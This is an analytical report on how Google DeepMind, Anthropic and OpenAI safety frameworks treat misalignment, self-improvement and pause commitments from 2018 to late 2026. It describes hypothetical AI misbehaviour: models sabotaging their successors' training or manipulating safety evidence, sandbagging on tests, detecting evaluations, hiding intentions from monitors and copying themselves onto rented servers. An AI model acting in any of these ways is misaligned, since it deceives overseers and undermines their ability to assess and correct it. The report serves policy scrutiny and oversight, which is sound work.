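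In April 2026 Google merged the two subjects. The old level 1 returned, almost word for word, as a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it will add safeguards. These commitments are much firmer than "illustrative only". However, Google can continue developing the model in the meantime, and it places this level in the lower tier of harm.

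Level 2 has no direct successor. Google now assesses severe misalignment risk using thresholds for research ability. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost. Google's reasoning seems to be that a model capable of this could also be dangerous in other ways. That may well be right, but a model that was excellent at evading monitors and mediocre at research would stay below the higher threshold.

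### Anthropic

Anthropic's original policy set a threshold for autonomous replication, and a model that reached it would automatically trigger stronger safeguards. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. In October 2024 it replaced the threshold with a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but does not automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that replication at the level it first considered did not justify the stricter standard. The same revision added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because rapid progress could outpace the company's ability to assess new risks.

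By early 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had both shifted their attention from models that copy themselves to models that do AI research, and Google DeepMind had dropped its own replication threshold. A reasonable argument for these changes is that a model that copies itself onto rented servers still has to earn money and avoid being found, whereas a model that does research inside an AI company already has computing power and access to code, and is supposed to be there.

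Anthropic wrote this concern into version 3.0 in February 2026. Its threshold for "high-stakes sabotage opportunities" covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. Anthropic's main near-term example is a model inside an AI company that manipulates the training of its successors or the evidence used to judge their safety. The threshold depends on both how people use a model and what it can do, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

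Another threshold covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Anthropic's working measure is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The consequences of reaching a threshold have changed more than the thresholds themselves. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage. The argument could combine limits on access, internal monitoring, tests showing that the model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. For automated research, Anthropic says the standard of evidence should be very high, because AI systems may have produced much of the evidence and could have manipulated it. Both are recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic expects to meet the one on sabotage but says it can't guarantee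 this.

Anthropic does require itself to produce a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must present the results of alignment tests, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

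This gives outsiders more to examine than a statement that a model scored below a threshold. A company has to explain why it believes a model won't sabotage its work, and readers can find weak steps in its reasoning. But a report that finds a high risk does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy promises delays only in certain situations that depend on competitors, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't yet show that it has contained the risk.

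| Policy | Danger from the model itself | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Named briefly | Model autonomy, four levels | Limits on release and development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Named | Self-improvement; none for research categories | Security at "high", halt at "critical"; research categories mostly studied |
| OpenAI, compliance document, 2026 | Named as loss of control | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | No deployment if remaining risk is unacceptable |
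| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Future work only | Autonomy, as misuse | Hold or extra precautions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Named as deceptive alignment | Two levels | Monitoring at level 1, research at level 2 |
| Google, September 2025 | Named | Two illustrative levels | None fixed; safety case for research models |
| Google, 2026 | Named | One level, in the lower tier | Regular risk assessment, safeguards if needed |
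| Anthropic, 2023 | Autonomous replication | Yes | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Loss of oversight through rapid AI progress | AI research; replication only a checkpoint | Safeguards for AI research; more testing at the checkpoint |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Named as sabotage | Sabotage and automated research | Risk Reports; delay only in some situations |

### Is misuse simply easier to measure?

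Companies may have firmer rules on misuse than on misalignment because they can test for misuse. To test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, testers ask it for help and grade the answers. For misalignment, they also need to know how the model would behave when it detects no monitoring, and it may detect the test. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, makes even tests of ability less reliable.

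The companies' statements partly support this. OpenAI formally requires a risk to be "measurable" before tracking it, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations". The framework itself adds that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Anthropic warns that its models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

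But difficulty of measurement doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic downgraded autonomous replication. It is one of the easier abilities to test, and OpenAI's 2023 framework already sketched suitable tests, such as whether a model could buy server space, complete freelance jobs or break through the defenses around its own weights. Neither company gave difficulty of measurement as its reason. OpenAI said the scenarios were immature, and Anthropic said the threshold had been set too low.

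Companies track self-improvement even though it is hard to measure. Google DeepMind's first policy gave the example of a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress, and its second gave a doubling of AI progress over 2020–2024 rates. Since version 3.0 the threshold has been progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no number. Google may judge this partly from its own experience of how fast its research is going, which is sensible but hardly a standard test.

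Version 3.0 of Google's policy called both misalignment and harmful manipulation, a kind of misuse, exploratory. Google set a recommended security level for harmful manipulation and applied its general rules on acceptable risk to it, but did neither for misalignment. If immature measurement were the only reason for this difference, Google should have treated the two similarly. Misuse thresholds can also be imprecise. The AI Lab Watch critic points out that OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons doesn't specify whether a model must enable nearly all novices or only one in ten thousand.

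Companies probably write firmer rules for misuse than for misalignment because they already know what to do about misuse. They can train a model to refuse, filter requests, ban accounts and protect the weights. Google DeepMind could offer only "future work" against a model that can hide its intentions from a monitor. Misalignment is also hard to measure, and nobody can show that a safeguard works without a test, but the lack of a remedy seems to matter at least as much. xAI uses a dishonesty benchmark as a threshold, which shows that a company can put a number on related behavior if it wants to, whether or not that number is a good measure.

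### Has misalignment gained ground since 2025?

Company policies clearly devote more text to misalignment and loss of control than they once did. OpenAI went from one sentence on alignment to an appendix on safeguards against misaligned models, and then to a risk category for loss of control. Google DeepMind first listed the subject as future work and later required an assessment. Anthropic now has to discuss its models' inclinations as well as their abilities.

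All three policies now cover some use of models inside the company, which is the more important gain. Rules that apply only before public release work reasonably well against misuse by outsiders, but they are much less useful against a misaligned model, which could interfere with research or security months before any customer uses it.

Firmness has improved less consistently, which counting pages or mentions would not show. Google's 2026 rules are stronger than its 2025 rules, but OpenAI's treatment of replication is weaker than it was in 2023. Anthropic's current policy describes the danger better than its earlier one but is less binding on the company when the danger appears.

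OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also went beyond its written rules. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the company's latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened containment and monitoring. OpenAI attributed the pause to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, early signs that its Astra model might have critical cyber capability, and rapid progress in its own research. None of the research categories written for misaligned models was among these reasons, although OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

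OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The 2025 framework lets OpenAI continue training a model with high self-improvement capability as long as security is adequate. The proposal would require an argument about the model's safety before training continues, whichever capability threshold the model had reached. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

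## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever scaling outpaced its safety measures. It kept a narrower form of that promise until February 2026. Since then its duty to delay has depended on what competitors are doing, which is why crossing its newer thresholds for sabotage and automated research mostly leads to a published report.

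### The promise of 2023

The commitment to pause depended on a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic modeled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials.

- ASL-1: no risk of catastrophe, as with a system that only plays chess.
- ASL-2: early signs of dangerous abilities, such as weapons information that is too unreliable to be useful. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
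- ASL-3: a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that the model could copy itself and survive without human help.
- ASL-4 and above: undefined. Anthropic promised to write the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained or stored a model, and deployment measures before anyone, including its own staff, used it. For ASL-3, containment meant security good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights and that states could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could deploy an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous topic without getting help from the model that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

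Anthropic made the commitment in a single sentence, which said that following the scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever scaling outran the company's ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. The sentence makes no exception for cost or competition. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so Anthropic couldn't get around the rule by improving a model without enlarging it. The "and/or" matches the two sets of measures, since Anthropic had to stop training if containment measures were missing and stop release if deployment measures were missing.

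A rule like this works only if the company notices the danger in time. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It aimed to design the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model just below the warning level at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and reach only two thirds of the dangerous level.

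If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would check whether the containment measures for the next level were ready. If they weren't, it would pause training and investigate.

1. If the warning was a false alarm, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume.
2. If the model was close to the next level, it would not resume until it had defined that level and put the containment measures in place.
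3. If the model had already passed the next level, it would lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It allowed one exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause a global catastrophe. An ordinary commercial race would not qualify. In such an emergency, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions substantially, but only in consultation with governments, and it would present its reasons publicly as far as possible.

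Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's work on the subject, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy that the company was adopting "unilaterally". In a statement about the UK AI Safety Summit, Anthropic said plainly that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, the company would not deploy it or train more powerful models until certain safeguards were in place.

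When Anthropic announced the policy, it called the commitments its "current best guess" and said that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company. Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental, such as a new level or a revised set of tests.

### Interim measures, 2024 and 2025

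In version 2.0, released in October 2024, Anthropic still described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The detailed rules gave it more room. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company couldn't put in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. This could mean any of the following:

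- Interim measures: Anthropic could use a quicker or simpler substitute that gave the same level of assurance. It might block some of the model's answers, switch to a weaker model for dangerous subjects, or keep the weights on an isolated network.
- Stronger restrictions: if no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights. It expected to need such steps only rarely.
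- A training pause: if a model still in training became as capable as the one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training it until that security was in place and the company had established that it was sufficient.

The commitment to pause training thus survived, with the same focus on security as in 2023. A footnote confirmed that training could continue with ASL-3 security but without the ASL-3 protections against misuse. Anthropic softened the rule on release. In 2023 a model without the required deployment measures had to wait, but the revised policy let the company release it with a substitute. Little was lost if the substitute was equivalent, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether it was, and they only had to share their plan with the board and the trust.

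Other parts of version 2.0 were stricter than before. Deleting a model's weights had been something for executives to discuss, but under version 2.0 Anthropic "will" delete them if everything else has failed. Anthropic would also treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it.

Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger for testing but extended the three-month interval to six months. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of testing could not support so precise a figure. On its policy page, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. Anthropic announced the revision as a significant update that reflected practical insights.

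A footnote contained the change that mattered most in the later dispute. If another developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. This exception could apply to an ordinary competitor, whereas the 2023 exception had required something close to an imminent catastrophe and consultation with governments.

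Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March, version 2.1 ended the promise to write the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat groups, and promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May, version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop, but left the rules on interim risk, deletion and the training pause unchanged. It still required security against theft by states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI research.

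### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. The long announcement explaining the rewrite does not contain the word "pause". Three months later, Anthropic's policy page had a redline (a copy with every change marked) for each small revision since, but none for version 3.0. Readers who wanted to know what had happened to the 2023 promise had to compare the old and new texts.

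Anthropic now divides its safety measures into two columns. The first contains what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second contains "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic believes these would keep catastrophic risk low if all developers followed them, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

The duty to delay is in an appendix on competitors. It applies only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and only in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can. The delay can end earlier if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic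 has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does.

If Anthropic has developed a highly capable model but lacks the safeguards that its policy calls for, its obligations depend on which version of the policy is in force.

| Situation | Version 1.0 | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
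|---|---|---|---|
| No rival will have such a model soon | Pause | Pause or equivalent interim measures | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Every rival with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Pause or equivalent interim measures | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| A rival is close behind and careless | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | As above, but Anthropic may lower the required safeguards | No duty to delay |
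| Anthropic can't tell how careful its rivals are | Pause | Pause or equivalent interim measures | Anthropic uses its best judgment |

The case of the careless rival matters most, because it is the kind of race that Bengio and colleagues warned about. It is also the most likely to occur if companies disagree about how much safety is enough. The appendix also doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model that can help people make biological weapons but can't automate research. Under version 2.2, such a model would have triggered the training pause if Anthropic's security had been inadequate.

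Anthropic still makes an unconditional promise about the weapons risk it already knew how to handle. Whatever other companies do, it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The table below sorts this and other earlier commitments by what happened to them.

| Earlier commitment | Version 3.0 | Outcome |
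|---|---|---|
| Pause training if security is inadequate | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Softened |
| Delete the weights if nothing else works | No counterpart in the policy | Dropped |
| Test after a fourfold increase in effective compute | Regular reports, plus an analysis when Anthropic judges a newly released model significantly more capable | Softened |
| Secure research-accelerating models against theft by states | A recommendation to the industry | Moved |
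| Prepare procedures and exercises for a training pause | No counterpart in the policy | Dropped |
| Notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | No counterpart in the policy | Dropped |
| Maintain ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse | Same duty | Kept |
| Commission a roughly yearly outside check on whether the company followed its procedures | Same duty | Kept |

Security is the clearest example of a commitment that changed. Anthropic now recommends that developers of highly capable models reach roughly "SL4" on a scale of security levels from the research organization RAND. Its own promise is to do "moonshot" research into unusually strong security. This research may eventually produce better protection than a fixed standard would have, but a company can do the research it promised and still have model weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

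### What Anthropic added

The main addition is the regular Risk Report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, rests its case on misaligned models on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims are worded more weakly, including one that the training process is only "somewhat unlikely" to have produced such misalignment. Readers can judge whether the four weaker claims justify the stronger one, which they could not have done with a bare statement that a model was below a threshold. However, the policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be before it continues, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision.

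Anthropic must meet extra conditions if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and justifies going ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway. The report must then compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors played a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

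These conditions resemble those in ARC Evals' 2023 competitor clause, but they are weaker in one respect because Anthropic only has to describe its efforts to change the situation, not exhaust them first. However, Anthropic must explain its reasoning in a public document, with redactions, which ARC Evals did not ask for.

The other new instrument is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, protection against misuse, and public policy. Anthropic calls these public goals that it will grade itself on, rather than "hard commitments". It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to reach it. It isn't entirely clear whether all of these are only goals, because the policy's table introduces several of them with "We will". One of these is a plan to log all critical AI development activities and have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by staff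 or models.

By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching the moonshot security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Neither shows much about safety, since a company can launch a project at any time. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a third, more demanding goal, which was to find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty. The bounty pays outsiders for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October. The result is measurable and the comparison is strong,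 but Anthropic assessed the result itself.

### From version 3.1 to December 2026

Readers of version 3.0 soon asked whether Anthropic could still pause outside the situations listed in the appendix. In version 3.1, on 2 April, the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so and that the change did not significantly alter the policy. This is correct, so the new sentence adds little. Any company is free to pause without a policy, and "consider" ranks well below "will" on Zhu's scale of firmness.

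The threshold for automated research changed more. It defines a "highly capable" model, and so determines when the duty to delay can apply and when outside review of a redacted report becomes compulsory. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had reached this threshold. Version 3.0 set the threshold at two years of AI progress compressed into one. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress would then mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

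Version 3.1 compared actual progress with the progress Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. If human-led progress had slowed by half and AI had made up the difference, the overall pace would look normal but would be double what people could have achieved without AI, so the threshold could apply. Version 3.4, released on 8 July, ruled this case out. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate seen before AI made significant contributions, and further acceleration must seem "likely" rather than just possible. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show. This is sensible, but the change also made the strictest duties left in the policy harder to trigger. The threshold still applies separately if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists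 and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Version 3.3, released on 26 May, broadened the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in one respect and narrowed it in another. The threshold now includes weapons whose effects would be comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the earlier text covered weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that. But a model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists a capable team would otherwise need, when previously it had only to help such a team significantly.

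Oversight mostly became stronger. Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction in the public report, but it also restricted access to the complete report inside the company. All staff with regular clearance had been entitled to see it. Now Anthropic must share it with at least 200 employees and give the others a version with minimal redactions. This slightly weakens a safeguard Anthropic had emphasized, that many employees could object if the public version was misleading.

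At the end of November, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had announced the pause in an essay. The pause's purpose is close to that of the 2023 promise, but that promise also covered training. Amodei (2026) also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on "whether its developers are willing (or required) to hold it back". Outside the two situations in the appendix, Anthropic's policy relies on the company's willingness to hold a model back.

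Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still listed version 3.4 as current, so the pause on releases had not by then led to a new version with a firmer rule.

### The case for the change

Anthropic gives its reasons partly in the policy and partly in the announcement of version 3.0. Put together, they form the following argument:

1. The danger to society depends on what all leading developers do, so one company's safeguards can't make it low.
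2. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The careful company also loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy.
3. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. The evidence turned out to be ambiguous, and the US government turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.
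4. At higher levels of capability, the necessary safeguards may be impossible for a single company.
5. Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but this would have defeated the purpose.
6. It is therefore better to promise what one company can achieve, and to publish the gap between that and what safety would require.

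The best evidence for the third step comes from biology. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended. The company had similar trouble assessing research ability. Two weeks before version 3.0, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

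Karnofsky had already made part of the defense in 2024, when he warned about the limits of voluntary promises and accepted escape clauses. On this view, if-then commitments were a way to develop tests and safeguards that governments could later require. A company that openly abandoned an unrealistic promise would do less harm to that project than one that kept the promise in name while quietly weakening it.

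This defense is most convincing if the early promises were always provisional, and less so if people relied on them, such as employees who joined Anthropic because of the policy or officials who saw it as a reason to delay regulation.

### Objections, and what the texts can settle

One objection is that Anthropic had presented its promise to pause as unconditional, and the documents from 2023 largely support this. Anthropic called the policy unilateral, singled out the pause as its most notable feature, and stated in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. In version 3.0, Anthropic describes the previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

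That description is not quite accurate. The promise was best known in its unconditional form, but from October 2024, for the last sixteen months it was in force, the policy contained the footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Version 3.0 extended this exception and made it the normal case.

A second objection, which *Taking control* anticipated in 2023, is that a promise gives little assurance if the company revises it when keeping it becomes inconvenient. The texts show that Anthropic changed the rule before the rule required it to pause. Anthropic says that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless competitors overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The threshold that Opus 4.6 was approaching would not have forced a pause, because it required ASL-3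 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misalignment. The next research threshold would have required security against attacks by states.

Anthropic can fairly reply that changing a rule early and in public is more honest than breaking it later. But the timing also supports the critics. The company met the ASL-3 requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and removed the rule when it foresaw requirements it might not be able to meet. A pause commitment is useful mainly when a company may be unable to meet the requirements, since a company that can meet them has no need to pause.

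Version 2.0 required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous whenever it couldn't show otherwise, so the rule could still be applied when it was unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it activated ASL-3 protections. As Anthropic says, ambiguity made it harder to persuade others, but it also made the company's own duty apply sooner. Ambiguity is therefore a reason to doubt that thresholds will lead to international agreement, but a much weaker reason to drop the pause.

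The claim that one company can't meet the highest standards is only partly supported. Anthropic quotes RAND's judgment that SL5, which is meant to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, is "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends roughly SL4 to the industry. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 is unachievable, and Anthropic had never defined its own ASL-4 standard in enough detail for anyone to check whether one company could meet it.

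The texts can't settle whether a lone pause would make the world less safe, because that depends on how far behind the other developers are, how careless they are, and whether a prominent company stopping would alarm governments enough to make them act. Every developer can also use the same argument. If each believes it is more careful than the others, none has a reason to stop first, and all of them continue. Anthropic tries to address this by promising to match its competitors once it has strong evidence that all of those with highly capable models are acting safely, but a single secretive competitor would keep that condition from being met.

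## OpenAI's Charter and Preparedness Framework

Five years before Anthropic promised to pause, OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing to build general AI if a careful rival was close to building it. The promise is still in the Charter but is missing from the principles OpenAI published in 2026. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework set a limit on how dangerous a model could remain after safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI replaced that limit with a judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough.

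### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

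The clause doesn't cover a careless rival, the case that later led ARC Evals and Anthropic to write exceptions into their policies. It also leaves OpenAI to decide whether another project is careful enough and whether it is ahead. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. Success at that would make it less likely that another project was clearly ahead.

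OpenAI's promise to help a competitor finish first is unusual for a company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), dated 26 April 2026, lists five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. None of them includes a promise to stop competing. The nearest equivalent is under resilience, where Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with others on serious problems before it goes further.

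| | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A careful project is close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI | Serious alignment, safety or societal problems |
| Action | Stop competing with that project and assist it | Collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects |
| Wording | "We commit" | "We expect" |
| OpenAI's own work | No longer competes with the other project | Continues once the problems are "sufficiently solved" |

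The new sentence is broader in one respect, since it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead, and the words "before proceeding further" suggest that OpenAI would pause its own work. But it is a forecast with no trigger that an outsider could check, and OpenAI could wait a month and then compete as before.

Euronews (2026) went a little too far in treating the new principles as the end of the promise, under a heading that began "OpenAI will no longer step aside". OpenAI's website still carried the Charter, with the clause intact, two months later, on 24 June. However, in its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) said that five core principles, the new ones, guided its work. The promise therefore remains in the Charter but is not among the principles OpenAI now cites, and it would be unwise to count on the company acting on it.

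Under adaptability, Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The document doesn't mention the Charter or explain why the clause is absent. One possible reason is that Altman no longer wants any single project to reach AGI first. In a blog post earlier that month, quoted by Euronews, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody has the ring. The Charter's clause would have concentrated effort in one project, which fits badly with sharing the technology broadly.

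By October OpenAI favored a slowdown coordinated among labs. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" combined with government measures, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Unlike the Charter's clause, such an arrangement could deal with careless rivals. But it requires other companies to agree, whereas OpenAI could have carried out most of its 2018 promise by itself.

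### Scores before and after safeguards

The 2023 Preparedness Framework made a firmer unilateral commitment. OpenAI would score each model twice in every risk category, on the scale from low to critical. The first score would cover the model without safeguards, in the most dangerous form testers knew how to produce, including versions trained further for a particular kind of misuse. For the second, testers would repeat the same tests with safeguards in place. In an illustrative scorecard, a model that could buy extra server space was rated "medium" for autonomy before safeguards and "low" afterward, because the safeguarded version failed to make the purchase.

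The first score determined how securely OpenAI had to guard the model. A model that scored "high" or above needed hardened security, because anyone who stole the weights could get around the safeguards. OpenAI could release a model only if its second score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below, except for work that made the model safer.

OpenAI would repeat the tests as often as necessary to catch any nontrivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's testing interval at the time was a fourfold increase in effective compute.

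The second score was the weak point because OpenAI defined it by tests of ability but allowed safeguards that those tests couldn't measure. For example, OpenAI noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties might be enough to lower the score to "medium". But restricting who can use a model doesn't change what it can do, so the tests would give the same result.

### The 2025 standard

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework assesses a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI now tests ability in a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and records the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model reaches a threshold, OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, evidence of how well they work, and an assessment of the remaining risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then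 judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's leaders can approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

A model at the high level must meet this standard before release, and one at the critical level must also meet it during development. OpenAI rightly says in the changelog that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to the people who repair them, and a company can lower the danger by controlling access and watching for abuse.

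In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the AI Lab Watch critic agreed that the new version reflects clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the critic objected that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be in the sections on safeguards generally, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also doesn't say how much risk may remain.

The 2023 limit was vague too, since OpenAI spoke only of "reasonably" assuring itself that development was safe, but OpenAI did describe each level. In cybersecurity, "medium" covered a model that, for example, more than doubled the speed of skilled operators at key tasks in an attack. If OpenAI had released a model that could do much more than that with its safeguards on, an outsider could have cited the description to argue that the company had broken its rule. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" provides much less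 basis for such an argument.

### One model under both rules

Both versions of the Preparedness Framework, in nearly the same words, rate a model critical if, without safeguards, it can devise and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. What OpenAI may do next with such a model depends on the safeguards.

| What the safeguards achieve | 2023 framework | Version 2, 2025 |
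|---|---|---|
| Nothing adequate yet | No release; no further development except to make the model safer | No release; halt development |
| The model can't devise an attack but can still carry out a detailed plan ("high" in 2023) | No release; development may continue | Depends on whether OpenAI judges the remaining risk sufficiently minimized |
| The model only makes skilled attackers about twice as fast ("medium" in 2023) | Release allowed | Release likely, unless another route to severe harm remains |
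| The model keeps its full ability, but only vetted defenders can use it, under close monitoring | Unclear, because the tests still show "critical" | Release allowed if OpenAI judges the risk sufficiently minimized |

The two rules agree when the safeguards are clearly inadequate, and mostly agree when they are very good. They differ in the second case because the 2023 rule barred public release of any model that remained "high" after safeguards, however persuasive the argument that monitors would catch attackers in time. Under version 2, that argument might be enough to permit release.

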